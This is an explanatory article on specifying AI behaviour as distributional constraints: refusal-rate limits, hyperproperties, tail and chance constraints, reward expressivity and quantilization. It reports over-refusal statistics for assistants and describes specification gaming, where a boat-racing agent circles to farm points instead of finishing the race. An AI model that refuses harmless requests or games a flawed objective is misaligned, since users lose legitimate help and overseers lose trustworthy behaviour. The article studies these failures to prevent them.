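# Specifying acceptable AI behavior as distributional constraints rather than per-action rules

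## What is a distributional constraint on behavior?

A behavioral specification states what an AI system may and may not do. Most specifications consist of rules that forbid, permit or require a kind of action. A distributional constraint instead applies to many actions taken together. It can limit how often something happens, how much harm the system does on average, or how differently it treats two groups of people. It is called distributional because it limits a probability distribution, which is the set of things the system might do and the probability of each.

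Suppose a bank requires its customer service assistant never to reveal a user's password and to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests. If the assistant prints a password, an examiner can tell from that answer and its context that it broke the password rule. If the assistant refuses to explain how a savings account works, the refusal is a mistake, but an examiner can't tell from that conversation alone whether the assistant exceeded the refusal limit. That depends on how it handled other harmless requests. In a batch of 100, the assistant stays within the limit if this is its only refusal, and exceeds it if it refuses four more.

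AI developers already publish refusal figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts the model declined to engage with. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on unnecessary refusals of harmless requests and safe handling of unsafe ones.

### Policies, traces and rules

In machine learning, a policy maps each situation to the probabilities of the system's possible actions (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For an assistant, the situation is the text so far, including any instructions from the operator, and the action is the next response. The probabilities matter because a language model normally draws its responses at random, so the same request can produce an answer on one try and a refusal on the next.

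A trace is the record of one complete run of a system, such as one conversation or everything an agent did while booking a trip. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a founding paper on requirements that go beyond single runs, treats a system as the set of all traces it can produce.

A per-action rule, such as the password rule, is a requirement that an examiner can check by looking only at one action and its context. A history-dependent rule also governs the next action, but the examiner needs a record of earlier actions to apply it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file, so whether a network write is acceptable depends on what came earlier in the trace. A cap of three refunds per conversation is also history-dependent, and the record it requires is a running count of refunds. A single trace is enough to prove a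 breach of either kind of rule.

A distributional constraint is a requirement on the probabilities or frequencies of behavior over many cases, which no single case satisfies or violates. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows how similar in form such a constraint can be to a rule. In its example, all of a text generator's outputs must concern sports, and half must mention a female character. Each feature is scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the target average is 1.0 for sports and 0.5 for female characters. An average of 1.0 allows no exceptions, so the sports target amounts to a rule on every output. The 0.5 target requires nothing of any particular output. By the same reasoning, the password rule is a rate limit of zero. Rate limits are a separate kind of requirement only between zero and one, where some have no equivalent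 per-action rule.

A requirement on an average is distributional when the average is taken across runs rather than within each run. Clarkson and Schneider compare a service agreement that keeps the mean response time in each run below one second with one that keeps the mean over all runs below one second. If 99 of 100 single-request runs take half a second and the other takes 20 seconds, the mean over all runs is about 0.7 seconds. The system therefore meets the overall agreement, but the slow run alone breaks the per-run agreement.

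They call any requirement on the whole set of a system's traces a hyperproperty, a class that includes more than distributional constraints. For example, it includes the security requirement that commands from users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Checking this requires comparing traces with one another, but not calculating a rate or average. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, places requirements on information flow, knowledge and robustness in the same class.

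Any rate also needs a reference population, the set of cases it is computed over. Anthropic measured over-refusal on prompts that touch sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, the company's consumer product, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of them. That would satisfy a 1% limit on those prompts, but it is weak evidence of the rate for a bank's customers, who send a different mix of questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 involved no fallback, the step in which safeguards hand a request to a different model. This figure can't be substituted for the over-refusal rate, or the reverse, because it counts sessions instead of prompts and the remaining sessions include requests that the safeguards flagged correctly.

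"At most 1%" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the policy's underlying probability of refusing or to the share of requests refused in a particular batch. A policy that refuses each harmless request with probability 0.5% meets the limit on the probability, but it will still exceed the limit on the batch, with two or more refusals, in about 9% of batches of 100.

### Three distributions behind one rate

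Suppose the bank runs 100 copies of its assistant, each with an equal share of the traffic, and measures an overall refusal rate of 1% on harmless requests. Very different systems could produce that rate. Every copy might always refuse the same 1% of requests and always answer the rest. Every copy might instead refuse any request at random with a probability of 1%, or 99 copies might refuse nothing while one misconfigured copy refuses everything. A customer can get past a random refusal by asking again, but that doesn't help if the request always triggers a refusal, and customers of the misconfigured copy get no service.

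The distribution over inputs describes what users send. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write it separately from the policy's distribution of responses to a given prompt. This separation is useful because the assistant's overall behavior can change even when the policy hasn't. For example, if tax season brings the bank more questions that its assistant tends to refuse, the refusal rate rises under the same policy.

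A single response is one draw from the distribution of outputs a model can give to an input, so measuring that distribution requires repeating the input. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management of Large Language Models* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes how to fix the prompt and the model's settings, run the task many times in fresh sessions with no earlier context, group answers that mean the same thing, and compute each group's share. The result holds only for that model, prompt and settings.

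A constraint can apply to this distribution alone, with a separate limit for every input and no averaging across inputs. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) models the effect of a vendor's training this way, as a cap on how far a model's recommendations in one scenario can move from their distribution under neutral wording. It measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the model recommends an option in 90% of neutral runs, shifting it to an even split requires a divergence of 0.51. If it starts at 99%, the same change requires 1.61. A limit of 1 would therefore allow the first shift but not the second.

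The distribution over deployments covers whole installations or copies of a system. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of the benign prompts on claude.ai and 0% through the programming interface with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model). On a separate set of harmful requests, the same trained model gave harmless responses 99.53% of the time on claude.ai and 94.67% through the interface with no system prompt. A limit that specifies only the model leaves unclear which of these installations has to meet it. Copies are also not independent safeguards, because a phrasing that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

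### Four strengths of constraint

Once the reference population is fixed, whoever writes the constraint still has to choose which feature of the distribution to limit. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 answers for harm, giving 990 of them a score of 0, nine a score of 1 and one a score of 100. Let C be the harm score of an answer drawn at random from this set.

An expectation constraint limits the average, E[C]. The total harm is 109, so the mean is 0.109.

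A chance constraint limits the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero, ten answers in 1,000 exceed it, or 1%.

A tail constraint limits the average within the worst given fraction of cases, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The worst 1% here is ten answers with a total harm of 109, so the tail average is 10.9. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the formal definition, which is the smallest value, over all cut-offs η, of

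η + E[max(0, C − η)] / (1 − β),

where 1 − β is the tail fraction. For these answers the best cut-off is 0, the average excess over it is 0.109, and dividing by 0.01 gives 10.9 again.

An every-case constraint limits the maximum, which is 100. Researchers call it an "almost sure" constraint because it must hold with probability 1.

The choice matters for a second set of 1,000 answers, of which 800 have harm 0 and 200 have harm 1.

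| Constraint | Example limit | 990 at 0, nine at 1, one at 100 | 800 at 0, 200 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Mean at most 0.15 | 0.109, passes | 0.2, fails |
| Chance | At most 1% with any harm | 1%, passes | 20%, fails |
| Tail | Mean of worst 1% at most 5 | 10.9, fails | 1, passes |
| Every case | Maximum at most 10 | 100, fails | 1, passes |

Which set is safer depends on what the scores mean. If harm 1 is a rude phrase and harm 100 is a serious injury, most people would prefer the set with 200 rude phrases, and only the tail and every-case limits select it. The chance constraint is the least sensitive to severity, because the share of harmful answers stays at 1% even if the score of 100 is raised to a million.

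The four types can be only partly ranked by strictness. If every case is limited to m, the tail average is at most m, and if the tail average is at most m, so is the mean. *Saute RL* (2022) describes the every-case form as much stronger than the average and CVaR forms. A chance constraint is harder to rank because it does not limit the harm in the cases it allows to exceed m. A tail limit does imply a chance limit, because if the worst 1% of cases average at most m, no more than 1% of cases can exceed m.

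Chittepu and colleagues treat the mean and the tail average as two weightings of one sorted list of costs. Weighting all 1,000 answers equally gives 0.109, and weighting only the worst ten equally gives 10.9. If the tail contains only the single worst answer, its average is the maximum. They criticize Safe RLHF, a method that trains a language model on human judgments to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a threshold. They object that such a limit gives no guarantee about rare, severe outcomes, and the arithmetic in the table supports this. The drawback of the stricter measures is that, in the set with one severe answer, both the tail average and the maximum depend almost entirely on that answer. If such answers occur once in 1,000 on average, more than a third of fresh samples of 1,000 will contain none.

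A tail limit also depends on which distribution it applies to. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the worst fraction of responses to each prompt separately. Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs across all prompts and responses, so a few dangerous prompts could account for the whole tail.

The same choices arise when harm builds up over a run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, includes a chance constraint that requires the robot to stay within a safe set of states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues note that this form is hard to solve directly, and that some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Keeping that number at or below δ guarantees that the chance constraint is met, because the probability of at least one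 unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. But this limit can be stricter than necessary. If one run in 100 goes wrong and spends ten steps in an unsafe state, the expected number is 0.1 per run, while the probability is only 0.01.

A constraint on an average over runs can allow individual runs to vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent gains one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops when it goes right. If no run may do more than 5 units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, so every run does exactly 5. This policy is history-dependent because the agent has to count its moves. If only the average damage is limited to 5, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Average damage is then exactly 5, but one run in six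 does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than 10.

### Four established forms

Researchers and engineers have developed four forms of distributional constraint most fully. Quantilization makes an agent draw its actions at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, as ranked by the agent's objective, which limits how far its behavior departs from that distribution. Fairness constraints limit how much the rate of a certain decision or error can differ between groups of people. A risk budget limits the total expected harm or failure probability over a stated period, fleet or set of tasks. Some authors instead use the term for the limit on any single risk, as *MultiRisk* (2025) does for two harmfulness scores and one uncertainty score of a language model's answers. Statistical process control limits the drift of a measured rate over time, using a control chart on which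 a value outside set limits means the rate has probably changed.

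## Can every requirement be rewritten as a rule about single actions?

Not every requirement can be rewritten as a rule about single actions, but many can if the system keeps a record of what it has done. For example, a system that keeps a running count of its refusals can replace "refuse at most 1% of harmless requests" with "do not refuse a harmless request once the count has reached the limit." This doesn't work for requirements about probabilities, or about situations that never arose, because a record of actual behavior doesn't contain them.

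### Allowed traces and allowed systems

Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. The password rule and the rule against writing to the network after reading a file are both trace properties. An examiner can check for breaches of either rule one trace at a time. Trace properties therefore cover per-action rules and history-dependent rules whose history lies within a single trace.

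A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems. A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all systems whose traces are all in P, but some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property.

The paper gives two service agreements that limit mean response time to one second. One applies the limit to each run, which makes it a trace property, because an examiner can reject the slow traces one by one. The other applies it to the mean over all runs and is not a trace property, because whether a slow trace is acceptable depends on the delays in all the others.

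A rule can sometimes replace such a requirement without being equivalent to it. Clarkson and Schneider mention limiting the maximum response time in each execution. If every response takes less than a second, the overall mean is also below a second. But the system described earlier, with 99 runs of half a second and one of 20 seconds, would break this rule even though its mean is 0.7 seconds.

Clarkson and Schneider's formula for the overall mean pools the response times into a set, which contains each value only once. Applied literally to those 100 runs, it averages 0.5 and 20 and gives 10.25 seconds. To express an ordinary average or rate, a specification has to give each trace a weight, normally its probability. Clarkson and Schneider show that states can carry the probabilities of the steps between them, so their framework can accommodate weights.

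*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) builds the weights into a formal language for specifications. A HyperPCTL formula can compare the probabilities of an outcome from two starting states. In one of the paper's examples, the system reaches the outcome from the first state with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and from the second with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so it satisfies a requirement that the two probabilities be equal. An older language, PCTL, can limit a single probability, such as the bank assistant's probability of refusing, but it can't relate probabilities from independent executions. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that, for extended versions of the two languages, a formula in one has no equivalent in the other. A limit on one rate is therefore simpler to state than a limit on the difference between two rates, though neither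 is a trace property.

### The removal test

By the definition of a trace property, removing some traces from a compliant system can never break a per-action rule, because the remaining traces are still allowed. A requirement that can be broken this way therefore can't be rewritten as a per-action rule. The traces must be removed whole, because cutting a step out of one could break a rule such as "answer every request."

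The requirement "half of the biographies are about women" cannot be rewritten as a rule about single biographies. Suppose a system writes 100 biographies, 50 of them about women, and an engineer removes 20 of those 50. Only 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, are about women, so the set no longer meets the requirement. But a list of acceptable biographies that allowed the original 100 would still allow the remaining 80, because their text has not changed.

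The bank's refusal limit fails the test too. An assistant that refuses one harmless request in 100 meets the 1% limit. If a help page then takes over 50 of the 99 questions the assistant was answering, the assistant refuses one request in 50, which is 2%.

Clarkson and Schneider give an example that does not involve a rate. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it outputs. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system complies, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. An engineer then refines the system, which means narrowing its choices, so that it always outputs the secret bit. The refined system does nothing that the original could not do, but it reveals the secret every time. Engineers often develop software by this kind of refinement, which preserves every trace property but can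 break a hyperproperty.

If removing runs can break a requirement, the requirement is not a trace property. But some requirements that survive removal are not trace properties either. For example, observational determinism requires that any two runs that look the same to a low-clearance user at the start continue to look the same to that user. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this requirement, but showing a violation takes two runs, so it is not a trace property.

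A second test, which also follows from the definitions, identifies these cases. It checks whether the requirement still holds when compliant systems are merged into one that can do whatever any of them could do. Merging never breaks a trace property, but it can break observational determinism, for example when one system always displays 0 and the other always displays 1. A requirement that survives both removing traces and merging any number of systems must be a trace property. If all the compliant systems are merged, the result complies, and so does any system formed by removing traces from it. A system therefore complies exactly when all its traces are in the merged system.

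### What a fixed reward can express

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a reward function is the numerical counterpart of a per-action rule. It gives a number to each action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines the claim that maximizing one such total captures everything people mean by goals and purposes, and aims to specify the conditions goals must meet for the claim to hold.

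A limit on average cost is hard to rewrite as a rule about single actions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action, with a reward and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and a cost of 0. Its average cost may be at most 0.1. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and cost are both p, so the best policy within the limit is to take the risky action 10% of the time.

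Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The risky action is then worth 1 − λ, and the safe action is worth 0.

- If λ is below 1, the agent does best by always taking the risky action.
- If λ is above 1, it does best by never taking it.
- If λ is exactly 1, every value of p is equally good, including p = 1, at which the average cost is ten times the limit.

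No penalty makes 10% the single best choice. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why. When an agent maximizes a single reward, at least one of its best policies is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. So even if a randomized policy meets a requirement better than every deterministic one, a single reward can at most make it tie with a deterministic policy. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but only an equal mix is safe if the opponent changes strategy.

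The post's example shows that the right behavior in a situation can depend on how common the situation is. An agent starts each task on the left or on the right. Starting on the right earns 1 point on the main score and 1 on a second score. On the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main score and −1 on the second. The average second score must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left in 60% of tasks, it can move right in at most two thirds of those tasks. If it starts there in 75% of tasks, the limit is one third. No single rule for what to do on the left, even one that specifies a probability, is best in both cases.

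*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the choices are linked over time. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area, which it has to cross to get from one region to the other. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in each of the three places. No fixed weighting of the places reliably produces this result. If the regions are worth more than the middle area, the agent does best by staying in one region permanently. If they are worth less, it does best by returning to the middle area every other step, which leaves only half its time for the regions instead of the required two thirds. If all three are worth the same, every policy scores the same.

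*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers problems with several reward functions and a criterion for trading them off. Theorem 1 proves that if a single reward function can express such a problem, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards. Corollary 5 applies this to maximizing one average while keeping another above a threshold. No single reward function can express that goal, except in degenerate cases where the two rewards rank all policies identically, no policy gets above the threshold, or no policy falls below it.

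These results depend on a strict definition of "express," which requires the reward to rank every pair of policies in the same order as the original goal does, not just agree on which policy is best. Skalse and Abate defend this definition by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They note that the weaker definition makes the question trivial, because any goal whose desired policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation then has a reward that expresses it.

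The 10% example doesn't depend on the stricter definition. Whatever rewards the two actions get, a policy's average score rises steadily with p, falls steadily with p or stays flat, so it can never peak at 0.1. A designer who only cares about the best policy can therefore ignore Corollary 5 when that policy is deterministic, but not when it has to randomize. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. Rewards that stay the same over time can't express the class of goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, a class that includes constrained problems.

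Scoring whole runs instead of single actions doesn't remove the limitation. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, determining whether each can express every ranking of policies that each of the others can. One assigns an arbitrary score to each complete run and ranks policies by their average score. It can't express the goal of making an outcome happen with at least a given probability, with no preference among probabilities above that threshold. If runs with the outcome score higher than runs without it, a policy that achieves the outcome 90% of the time ranks above one that achieves it 60% of the time, even though both meet a 50% requirement. This is true even though the score can depend on everything that happened in the run.

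This comparison uses the same strict definition as Skalse and Abate and covers only policies that depend on the current state, not on history. Subramani and colleagues leave open how hard each kind of goal is to train for, but they suspect that the most expressive kinds are intractable in general.

A defender of rewards can reply that the goals rewards can't express are unreasonable, a tension that Subramani and colleagues acknowledge. Under a standard theorem of decision theory, preferences that satisfy four axioms of rationality can be represented by average scores, so a goal that can't be represented this way must violate an axiom. The 50% threshold violates the axiom of independence, which says that two equally good options remain equally good after each is mixed with the same third option. A system that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds both meet the threshold. If each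 is swapped half the time for a system that never succeeds, the success rates become 25% and 50%, and only the second meets the threshold. This is a good argument against treating a threshold as a description of what someone values, but it is weaker against a threshold that a regulator or operator sets as a limit, because a limit only has to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

### The case for memory and counters

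The results on single-step rewards assume that the current state doesn't record what the agent has already done. Adding that record to the state removes much of the difficulty. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception to another of their theorems, which says that single-step rewards can't reproduce the standard forms of risk aversion about an agent's total reward. The theorem need not hold in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so the state reveals the whole history.

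*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) turns this into a method. It adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalizes runs that exceed the limit. With an infinite penalty, every run must stay within the limit. With a large enough finite penalty, the best policy keeps the average cost within the limit, although other policies that do so may earn more reward. Other penalty settings reproduce chance constraints and tail constraints. This is compatible with the result about scoring whole runs, because the method works as long as the best policy complies, even if it ranks other policies incorrectly.

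Tasks with no natural end need a different penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the running total, but replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one that depends on how much each step changes that total. This makes it possible to prove limits on both the reward the agent loses while learning and the amount by which it breaks the constraint.

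Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the agent a memory of one number per constraint. While it operates, the agent raises the penalty λ when it is over the limit and lowers it when it is under. In the risky-action example, suppose λ starts at 0, rises by 0.45 after each risky action and falls by 0.05 after each safe one, and the agent takes the risky action whenever λ is below 1. It takes three risky actions in a row, which brings λ to 1.35, and then eight safe ones, which bring it down to 0.95. It then repeats a cycle of one risky action and nine safe ones, which is exactly 10%. The changing penalty needs no randomness to produce this behavior, which no fixed penalty could produce reliably.

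With such updates to λ, the agent's memory of how well it has met its constraints, a single run provably meets them in the long run with probability 1. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent can estimate its current performance without bias. The agent must keep updating λ after training. If an engineer freezes λ at some value, the agent goes back to always or never taking the risky action, or to having no preference between taking it and not.

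The general argument for counters is that the same requirement can be a trace property or a hyperproperty, depending on where a trace ends. If each conversation is a trace, the bank's limit on refusals is a requirement on many traces. If the complete log of a month's conversations is a single trace, the limit becomes a trace property, and a history-dependent rule can enforce it. Clarkson and Schneider use a similar step to verify hyperproperties whose breach can always be proved with a fixed number of traces, k. They run k copies of the system side by side and check the combined run as one trace. Fairness shields keep a running record of differences between groups.

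This argument is correct for many practical limits, but it depends on several conditions.

Suppose 100 copies of the assistant each handle 50 harmless requests. A 1% limit on refusals allows 50 among the 5,000 requests. If each copy keeps its own count, its share of the 50 is half a refusal. Rounding down forbids all refusals, and rounding up allows 100, or 2%. Only a count kept in shared memory lets the copies use the 50 refusals wherever they are needed.

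For a rate, the shared record needs only two totals, but other hyperproperties need much more. Finkbeiner describes monitors that store every trace seen so far and check each new one together with the earlier ones. Such a monitor could detect a breach of observational determinism.

If the agent will take exactly 1,000 actions, a 10% limit allows 100 risky actions at any point in the run, so the first 100 actions could all be risky. If nobody knows when the run will end, the designer can apply the limit at every step, which prevents the agent from taking its first risky action until the tenth step. Or the designer can apply it only in the long run, which permits any temporary excess. For example, the agent with the moving penalty takes three risky actions in its first 11, or 27%.

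Without a horizon, a monitor also can't reach a final verdict. Clarkson and Schneider point out that however slow a finite set of observed responses is, enough quick ones could still bring the overall mean below the limit. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a monitor has to allow for traces the system hasn't produced yet. It obtains definitive verdicts for monotone requirements, where further traces can't reverse a success, or can't reverse a violation. A limit on a rate is not monotone, because later cases can push the rate either up or down, so a verdict on it is final only when the batch is complete.

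A limit on how often something happens can be rewritten as a rule about single actions only if the system can measure the frequency in time to act on it. Suppose a bank wants to limit how often its assistant refuses harmless requests. When the assistant refuses one, it has usually mistaken the request for a harmful one, so it won't count the refusal. Someone else has to label the requests, often after the decision. Rare failures are also hard to measure. After 10,000 runs, the count of failures will most likely be zero whether the probability of failure is one in a million or one in 100,000. The system can add up estimated risks instead, but its compliance then depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

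A counter controls how often an agent takes a risky action, which can be stricter than the original requirement. An agent that takes the action with probability 10% will take it more than ten times in about 42% of batches of 100, while a counter can prevent this entirely. But the counter doesn't give each case a 10% chance. After its first few steps, the agent with the moving penalty takes the risky action on every tenth occasion and never in between, so anyone who has seen the log can predict the next one. The right frequency is therefore not enough if the requirement is that applicants with equal claims have an equal chance, or that nobody can predict which cases an inspector will select.

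*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomization raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability, for instance when chance decides what a customer sees on a website. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible but doesn't explain why one customer was treated differently from another. A counter has a similar weakness, because the answer a customer gets can depend on how many unrelated customers came before.

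A rule with memory of past actions cannot enforce a requirement that refers to runs that did not take place. In the example of the secret bit, the output must be independent of the secret, but a deployment with a single fixed secret gives no evidence of what the system would have output under a different one. Similarly, a limit on the distribution of answers to a prompt cannot be enforced from the record if that prompt arrives only once. Testers can repeat the prompt or change the secret, but they are then examining the policy itself, not enforcing a rule on its record.

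### A classification of requirements

Requirements therefore fall into three classes. A requirement is reducible if an equivalent per-action rule exists. It is reducible with memory if an equivalent rule exists but the system needs a record of its history to apply it. It is not reducible if it concerns probabilities or comparisons that no record of actual behavior can settle. A stricter per-action rule may still guarantee a requirement in the third class. For example, if an agent must keep its probability of taking a risky action below 10%, a rule that forbids the action meets the requirement, but the agent loses all the reward it could have earned by taking the action within the limit.

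A limit on a rate can belong to either of the last two classes, depending on whether it applies to the requests in a log or to the policy's underlying probability.

| Requirement | Class | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal a password | Reducible | One action and its context |
| Never write to the network after reading a file | Reducible with memory | A record of the current run |
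| Refuse at most 1% of this month's harmless requests | Reducible with memory | A count shared by all copies, and prompt labels showing which requests were harmless |
| Make exactly half of a batch of 100 biographies about women | Reducible with memory | A count and the size of the batch |
| Refuse each harmless request with a probability of at most 1% | Not reducible | Repeated trials of the same request, or direct access to the policy's probabilities |
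| Keep the possible outputs independent of a secret | Not reducible | A comparison of runs with different secrets |
| Keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million | Not reducible | An estimate of the probability, since a count will usually be zero |

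## How does quantilization limit harm from a flawed objective?

A designer can rarely write down everything that matters about a task, so an AI system usually works from an approximate objective. If the system always takes the highest-scoring action, it will pick out any action whose score is far too high. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It earned the most points by circling to hit one boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

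Quantilization reduces this danger without correcting the objective by drawing at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper*, the base distribution could weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent then behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

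### The 1/q bound

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the top ones until their total base probability reaches q. If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer counts only the part of that action's probability that fits. It drops all the other actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

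Since no action's probability grows by more than the division by q, the quantilizer's probabilities Q(a) satisfy

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

The agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is a factor of 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds for every cost function, so nobody needs to know which one is correct. In effect, it constrains the expected cost of every harm the designer forgot to mention.

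Suppose an agent's base distribution gives equal probability to 1,000 actions, which its objective scores from 1 to 1,000. The highest-scoring action is catastrophic, but the objective omits this harm, which would subtract 5,000 points if counted. A maximizer takes that action every time. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses evenly among the top 100 actions, so it takes the catastrophic one 1% of the time, ten times as often as the base distribution would.

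| q | Chance of catastrophe | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base distribution) | 0.1% | 500.5 | 5 | 495.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 950.5 | 50 | 900.5 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 995.5 | 500 | 495.5 |
| 0.001 (always takes the top action) | 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer achieves about 90% of the possible improvement in score over the base distribution. A per-action rule could remove the catastrophe, but only if someone knew which action to forbid. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

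The overview also warns that designers will be tempted to adjust the setting that controls the strength of optimization. As the table shows, the average score keeps rising as q falls, but the result after the hidden cost gets worse below q = 0.1, and the designer sees only the score. Choosing q well requires an estimate of the average hidden cost under the base distribution, which is 5 here. If that average were 500, copying the base distribution would be best.

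### Why no other strategy does better

Quantilizers get the highest expected score of all strategies that keep every non-negative cost to at most 1/q times its base level.

The first step is to show that any strategy P that meets this requirement must satisfy P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a. Suppose some action a\* breaks this limit, and let the cost be 1/p(a\*) for taking a\* and 0 for everything else. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, while the strategy's is P(a\*)/p(a\*), which is more than 1/q and so violates the requirement. If the base distribution never takes a\*, any positive cost on a\* gives the same contradiction, because the base distribution's expected cost is zero and the strategy's is not.

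The second step maximizes the expected score under these caps. The best plan is to give the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the next action, until the probabilities add up to 1. Moving probability to a lower-scoring action can't raise the expected score. Since each cap is p(a)/q, the probabilities reach 1 when the chosen actions have a total base probability of q, so the result is by definition a q-quantilizer.

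The limit on harm depends on the agent choosing at random. An agent that instead maximizes the score plus a bonus for actions that are common under the base distribution usually settles on one action. In the example, all 1,000 actions are equally common and get the same bonus, so this agent takes the catastrophic one every time. Carey points out that where actions vary continuously, each action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that settles on one has no limit on its hidden loss.

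### Repeated choices

The bound applies to one choice. If the 0.1-quantilizer makes 100 independent choices, its chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 10% for an agent that copies the base distribution. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 instead of 0.1, which is still ten times the base level. The bound on expected cost therefore still holds over repeated choices if the total cost is the sum of the costs of each choice.

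It fails when the harm comes from a combination of choices. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Suppose that in each of two games an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, that the base distribution is uniform, and that q is 1/8. A designer can apply quantilization in two ways:

- If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1.
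- If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

Now suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that quantilizes each game produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times the base level. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one only one time in eight, so its expected harm is eight times the base level, but its average total is also lower, about 1.67 instead of 1.875.

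With n separate choices, the cap on a whole sequence is (1/q)ⁿ. To keep that cap at 10 over 100 choices, a designer would have to set q to about 0.977 for each choice, so the agent could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time.

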